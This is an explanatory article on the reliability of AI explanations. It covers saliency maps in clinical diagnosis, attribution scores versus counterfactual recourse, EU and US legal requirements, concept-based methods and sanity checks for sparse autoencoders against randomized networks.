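AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US patient-safety agency, reports that three of the cases used a deliberately biased model. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one such model, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Its maps marked features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density.

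Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The changes from there, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which wasn't a significant improvement. Clinicians mainly lost specificity, meaning they diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faulty maps to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

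The test was hard partly because each clinician saw only three biased cases, in a web survey, and a model's reliance on bones is easier to recognise after thirty scans than after three. But doctors on a ward also see one patient at a time, and nobody tells them that a model may be faulty. The result agrees with the studies of people judging defective models, where maps alone rarely led anyone to reject a model.

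A plain warning about AI error may help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with advice from a biased AI, and reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted its bias. The syndromes and the AI were fictitious, so we don't yet know how well this applies to trained clinicians.

### Why a score is not an instruction

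The person on the receiving end of a decision has a different need. They want recourse, a change they can make to the input that would change the decision. An attribution score doesn't supply one, and a linear model is enough to show why. Suppose a lender approves applications with a score of at least 0, computed as

$$s = 2 + 0.2\,(h - 12) + 0.5\,(w - 4) - (k - 2),$$

where $h$ is the length of the credit history in years, $w$ is income in tens of thousands of dollars and $k$ is the number of open loans. The average applicant has $h = 12$, $w = 4$ and $k = 2$, and scores 2. An applicant with $h = 2$, $w = 3$ and $k = 3$ scores −1.5 and gets a rejection. With the average applicant as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give:

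| Feature | Attribution | What would reverse the decision by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | −2.0 | 7.5 more years |
| Open loans | −1.0 | Repaying two loans |
| Income | −0.5 | $30,000 more a year |

These attributions are completely accurate. The largest is for credit history, which the applicant can't speed up. The second largest suggests that the loans matter, but repaying one raises the score only to −0.5, which is still a rejection. The applicant would have to repay two, leaving them with fewer loans than average. The attribution doesn't show this because it measures only the distance to the baseline. Repaying one loan and earning $10,000 more would also be enough. To find either option, the applicant needs the formula or someone who can run it.

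For a deep network, even the sign of a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score is an unreliable guide to which way to change a feature, because it can be the same whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. People also often can't change one feature alone. For example, someone who works longer hours to raise their income may have to give up a course that also counts in their favour.

### The conflict between recourse and robustness

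*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always point in a useful direction for every model and also be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never makes the explanation jump.

Their definition of recourse is generous. Let $x$ be the user's present features, and suppose the user can reach any $y$ within a distance $\delta$ that also respects their constraints, such as not getting younger. The user is satisfied if the benefit $u(x,y)$ of moving from $x$ to $y$ is at least $\tau$. An attribution method $\varphi$ is recourse sensitive if, whenever a satisfactory $y$ is within reach,

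$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad\text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some satisfactory } y .$$

So the attribution only has to point towards an option that works. Any such option will do, and the attribution's length doesn't matter. If no option within reach would satisfy the user, any attribution is allowed.

The theorem covers every benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, provided that satisfying the user is possible but not automatic. The input space must also contain a line longer than $\delta$ along which the user can move. For every such benefit, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

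Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired their main example. Suppose an automatic check requires contrast between a person and the background. Let $x$ be the background's average brightness minus the person's, on some scale, and let the model's score be $f(x) = x^2$. The user wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can change $x$ by up to 2.

| Present x | Present score | Best score from a lighter background | Best score from a darker background |
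|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

At $x = -1$ only a darker background helps, so the attribution must be negative. The same is true for every $x$ below −0.75, and for every $x$ above 0.75 the attribution must be positive. If the attribution varies continuously, it must therefore be 0 somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. In that range the user could succeed by making the background either darker or lighter, but an attribution of 0 points in neither direction, so it doesn't help them.

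Familiar methods fail here in different ways. SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which is right everywhere except at 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x^2$, which is positive on both sides, so a user at $x = -1$ who follows it moves the wrong way. Fokkema and colleagues found similar failures with photographs. For one rejected photograph, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of 0, SHAP gave each a tiny negative score, and a version of LIME gave each a large positive one. Lightening the person and the background together leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these maps showed the user that a darker background would have worked.

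The theorem shows only that some models have this problem. A linear model doesn't have it when the goal is to reach a preferred class. But the problem arises whenever some people have to move one way, others have to move the opposite way, and a group in between could do either. Fokkema and colleagues expect this in most models beyond the simplest, and adding one squared term to a linear model can be enough to cause it.

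### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the user a changed input that would get the desired result, usually the one closest to the current input. An example is "If you repaid two loans, the model would approve you." Unlike the attribution scores, it gives both the size and the direction of the change. If the search respects the user's constraints, it won't suggest changes the user can't make, such as a longer credit history.

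By this definition, counterfactuals always provide recourse when it is within reach, so the theorem implies that they can't always be robust. In the photograph example, suppose the check requires a score of at least 1. With $x = 0.1$ the nearest acceptable photograph has $x = 1$, and with $x = -0.1$ it has $x = -1$. Two people with almost identical photographs therefore get correct but opposite advice, one to lighten the background and the other to darken it.

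Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict, which seems right for someone who needs one step that works. Two similar applicants who compare their advice could still find the differences arbitrary. Exact ties between counterfactuals are rare, but near every tie a small change to the input can reverse the advice, so more than a few people could be affected.

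There are three ways to soften the conflict. The system can offer a set of options, such as a lighter or a darker background, and the set can change smoothly even though a single recommendation can't. It can also describe the change using something more abstract than the original features, such as contrast. The score rises steadily with contrast, so "increase the contrast" is sound advice for everybody, on either side of 0. The third way is to use a model whose acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on the straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The nearest acceptable input is then unique and moves smoothly with $x$, but few useful models are that simple.

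Non-experts seem to like counterfactuals for images as well. In a randomized study, rated the most rigorous of those in the clinical review, 118 people saw counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. Counterfactuals scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. None of the participants had clinical expertise, so the study doesn't show that doctors would diagnose better with counterfactuals.

### What the law asks for

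No major law on automated decisions requires a saliency map. The EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but then Article 22 gives the person a right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

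In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the company holding the data must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It added that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough, which is much closer to a counterfactual than to a list of attribution scores.

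The EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems the EU is phasing in, addresses both kinds of user. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 14 requires developers to enable the people who oversee such systems to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The results from clinicians in the *JAMA* study suggest that attaching a heat map won't achieve this. In the United States, Malcom and Smith report, Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for clinicians to be able to review the logic of medical AI.

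US credit law requires something more like an attribution. Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must give the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. The official commentary accepts several ways of choosing these reasons, including listing the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a linear scorecard, this is exactly Integrated Gradients with the average applicant as the baseline. Under the commentary, lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. In the loan example, a notice that named the credit history first and the open loans second would meet this standard, but the applicant might repay one loan and be rejected again.

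## Choosing another kind of explanation and checking it too

Some alternatives to saliency maps score concepts instead of pixels, and others identify features the network has learned internally. These explanations are often easier to read than a heat map, but they need the same checks, and some do no better on them.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues, who ran the caption experiment, also proposed a way to measure how sensitive a class is to a concept of the user's choice. The method is known as TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user takes these steps:

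1. Collect a few dozen photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The vector $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. Take a photograph $x$ of a zebra, with activations $a(x)$ at that layer, and compute how fast the zebra logit $h$ changes when the activations move along $v$:

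$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v .$$

5. Do this for many zebra photographs. The TCAV score is the share for which $S(x)$ is positive.
6. Repeat everything with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

If the gradient is (2, 1) and $v$ is (0.6, −0.8), then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and the photograph counts as positive. The last step is necessary because a random set of photographs also produces a vector.

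The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. If stripes raise the logit slightly in 95 of 100 photographs and lower it sharply in the other five, the score is 0.95. At the layer just before the logits, the gradient is the same for every image, so each run gives a score of either 0 or 1. Over 500 such runs, an average of 0.56 would be statistically significant, though it hardly suggests a strong link between stripes and zebras.

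The significance test also doesn't replace a test on a randomized network. Suppose the last layer has random weights. The striped photographs stay the same in all 500 runs, so $v$ may barely change, and its product with the random weights can keep the same sign. TCAV then gives a consistent score of 0 or 1 for a network that can't recognise zebras. That score would be correct, since the network's output does respond to stripes, but nobody could infer from its significance that the network had learned anything about zebras.

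TCAV also has the limits of other gradient-based methods, and it can test only concepts that someone has already thought of, as in the hidden-signal study.

### What the examples decide

The vector computed for a concept can depend on which photographs are used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, once using labelled images from ADE20k and once using labelled images from Pascal. They computed vectors for 32 concepts, and most of the vectors detected their concept well in both collections. Yet each concept's two vectors had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, meaning they were almost at right angles.

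This is less serious than it sounds, because a layer with hundreds of units usually has many directions that separate the same two sets of images. But $S(x)$ depends on which of these directions the classifier happens to find. A simpler method in the same study, which predicts the model's output from the objects in an image, gave conflicting explanations. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

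Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using example images that resemble the model's training data. They also question whether the concepts are simpler than the classes they are supposed to explain. They scored how reliably a classifier could pick out each concept and each scene. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet" and 18.8% for "shower". It seems doubtful that a network relies on showers to recognise bathrooms if it recognises bathrooms more reliably.

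The comparison isn't quite even, because the scene scores came from a network trained for that purpose, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of existing features. A network could also use an unreliable shower detector together with other clues. Still, a concept that is hard to detect in a network's activations is a poor candidate for explaining what the network does.

Long lists of concepts are hard for people to use, too. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they had to check 8, and 56.8% when they had to check 32. With the 8-concept explanations, they correctly predicted which of four answers the model would give 64.8% of the time. People who saw only example images were correct 60.0% of the time and worked faster.

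Another difficulty is that a concept may not correspond to a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with zebras, tigers, lions and cows. To put numbers on this example, suppose a layer has two units, with zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Each species has its own corner of a square, so a linear last layer can tell them apart. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the unstriped ones. With equal numbers of each species, the average activation is (0, 0) for both striped and unstriped animals, so the difference between the averages gives no direction either.

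Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use a curved boundary, which can enclose several clusters. Their score for a class is the share of its images that fall inside the concept's region. In the example, zebras score 1 for stripes, as they should. But the score uses only the activations, not the logit, so randomizing every layer above would not change it. It shows that the network represents stripes in zebra photographs, but not whether the answer "zebra" depends on them.

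### Finding concepts automatically

Some methods find concepts automatically. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut 50 photographs from a class into patches of three sizes to capture textures, parts and whole objects. They ran each patch through the network, grouped patches with similar activations, discarded patches that fitted no group well, and gave each group a TCAV score.

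Thirty participants had to pick the odd one out of six patches, and they were right 99% of the time for the automatic groups and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. This is good evidence that people find the groups coherent, but it is poor evidence that the groups reflect training, since an untrained network might also group patches of similar colour and texture.

Editing the images gives better evidence about the model. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted patches of a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages. The top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of 50 training photographs the researchers inspected.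 A collage of jerseys could be enough for the network to classify it as "basketball".

ConEx, a 2026 method from Elisha and colleagues, also shows where each concept appears. A language model suggests visible attributes for a class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation program searches the photographs for them, and ConEx keeps those that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and cover enough of the object. For each concept, it takes the average activation of patches that contain the concept and subtracts the average of patches that don't. It uses the resulting vector to map where the concept appears, and multiplies that map by an LRP map for the class. It then weights each concept's map by how far the class probability falls when the concept's area is blanked out, and adds up the weighted maps.

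On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx had the lowest deletion area, 8.5 on a scale of 100, compared with 9.5 for the next-best method. But ConEx computes its weights by blanking out areas and measuring how much the probability falls, which is nearly the same procedure as the deletion test. A benchmark of artificial birds with removable parts is a more independent test. ConEx also did best there, with a correctness score of 0.64. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between its scores and the effect of removing each part, since 0.5 on the correctness scale means no correlation.

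In one study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% with the 2019 method. This measures whether people recognise the concepts, not whether they can predict the classifier's output.

Elisha and colleagues report no test on a randomized network. Such a test would be useful because the concept map in their formula doesn't depend on the last layer's weights. If those weights were random, the final map could change in strength and favor different concepts, but it would still lie on the beak and the ears. Multiplying by the input causes the same problem at a lower layer.

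ConEx is also a poor tool for finding spurious signals. A language model asked to describe a horse won't mention a copyright tag, and a signal in the background fails the requirement to cover part of the object. The absence of snow or bamboo from a ConEx map can be falsely reassuring, because the method never tested them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts or labelled examples. They rest on the hypothesis that a layer with $n$ units can represent far more than $n$ features, each as a direction, provided that only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo it by rewriting the layer's activations $x$ as

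$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c),$$

where $m$ is much larger than $n$, the $d_j$ are learned directions and most of the $z_j$ are 0. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the $z_j$. Some versions, called TopK, instead keep only the $k$ largest.

A language model then reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". To score the description, a language model uses it to predict where else the feature will be active.

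An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's activations well without finding the features the network uses. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network adds (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "grass". A photograph of a dog on grass gives (1, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild this from both directions, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or from one diagonal direction, with a penalty of about 1.41. If dogs and grass often occur together, training may favor a single "dog on grass" feature, even though the network represents the two separately.

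Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomization test to this method. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word vectors and others had random ones. As a control, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, drawing new noise even when a word was repeated.

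For the largest model, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, descriptions from the random copies scored lower than those from the trained model.

The control suggests that this happens because a random network still gives the same word a consistent effect on the activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "dog" and a language model can describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues point out that multiplying by a weight matrix preserves superposition. If $x = Dz$ with sparse $z$, then $Wx = (WD)z$, so the same sparse features remain, but in new directions. They also found signs that random layers make activations sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

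In this sense the autoencoder may describe the random network correctly, and the score is misleading. The range of words on which features are active did distinguish the trained model from its random copies. In the trained model, this range was wider in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random copies, features in later layers were still active on only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores for descriptions don't show that autoencoders learn something from trained models. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

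In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, but randomized parts of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. They then measured how much of the variance in the model's activations each autoencoder reconstructed, and how well it could make precise edits, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

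| Autoencoder | Variance rebuilt | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions held near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder weights $W$ fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different autoencoder designs. Descriptions scored 0.88 when directions were held near their starting points, compared with 0.90 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

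The directions kept "near" their starting points still had a lot of room to learn. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully fixed versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse at rebuilding and editing. They did well at one task. With directions fixed at random, the best single feature for a concept such as sentiment identified it with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as after full training. With 73,728 features to choose from, one may well match by luck.

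Artificial data with known features removes this ambiguity. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, into activations with 100 dimensions. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every feature was equally common. The choice of design matters a great deal, and they describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a case against sparse autoencoders.

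### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions, but only by chance, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need protection against the same kind of error. It demonstrates this by running 300 film reviews through BERT with entirely random weights. Many components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, which is real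 because a random network still passes on information about which words a review contains.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on $B$ randomized networks and count how many give a result at least as good as the trained one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. Getting $p$ below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks.

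Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. Another experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of named places. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and adding random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing suggests. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a layer learned nothing about sentiment, since a probe trained on 1,000 reviews may be too weak to detect it.

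This test improves on the one for saliency maps by measuring how well an explanation fits rather than how much it changes, so pure noise can't pass. But although it can show that a trained network has something random ones lack, it can't show whether an explanation describes the network correctly. The paper suggests scoring attribution methods by how well their scores match the effects of real interventions. A perfect method would match them in the random networks too, so every random network would tie with the trained one and $p$ would be 1.

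An explanation that beats random networks also isn't necessarily the only good one. The paper gives an example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "The network works through $A$" and "the network works through $B$" both predict every output correctly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help because the two are equally simple, but intervening on the units does. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation by $B$ alone can't predict. Setting $B$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 rules out $A$ alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

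It answers five other views:

- **Better methods will solve the problem.** Many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls.
- **A network implements one true algorithm.** Even so, researchers need evidence that singles it out.
- **Simplicity can decide.** Sometimes it can, but not between $A$ and $B$.
- **Explanations only need to describe a function's behavior.** That covers what the outputs are, but a claim that a unit causes an output requires intervening on it.
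- **Usefulness is what counts.** A test of usefulness also needs a control.

Studies of saliency maps support the last reply, since a map that didn't depend on the classifier helped people about as much as one that did. The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework, which seems right as long as nobody presents the resulting hypothesis as a finding.

### Which explanation for which question

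| Question | Explanation to try | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of this image should I examine? | Saliency map | Edit that part and run the model again |
| Does a property I can name matter for this class? | Concept activation vector | Use two separate sets of examples, then add or remove the property in real images |
| Which properties have I failed to think of? | Automatic groups of patches, without a filter that excludes backgrounds | Remove each group from the images, and remove random patches of the same size |
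| What does a layer of a language model represent? | Sparse autoencoder or probe | Run the same analysis on at least 20 randomized networks |
| Does the model use what the layer represents? | Intervention on the feature | Compare with random directions of the same size, and look for a second pathway |
| What would change this decision? | Counterfactual | Run the model on the changed input, and ask whether the person can make the change |
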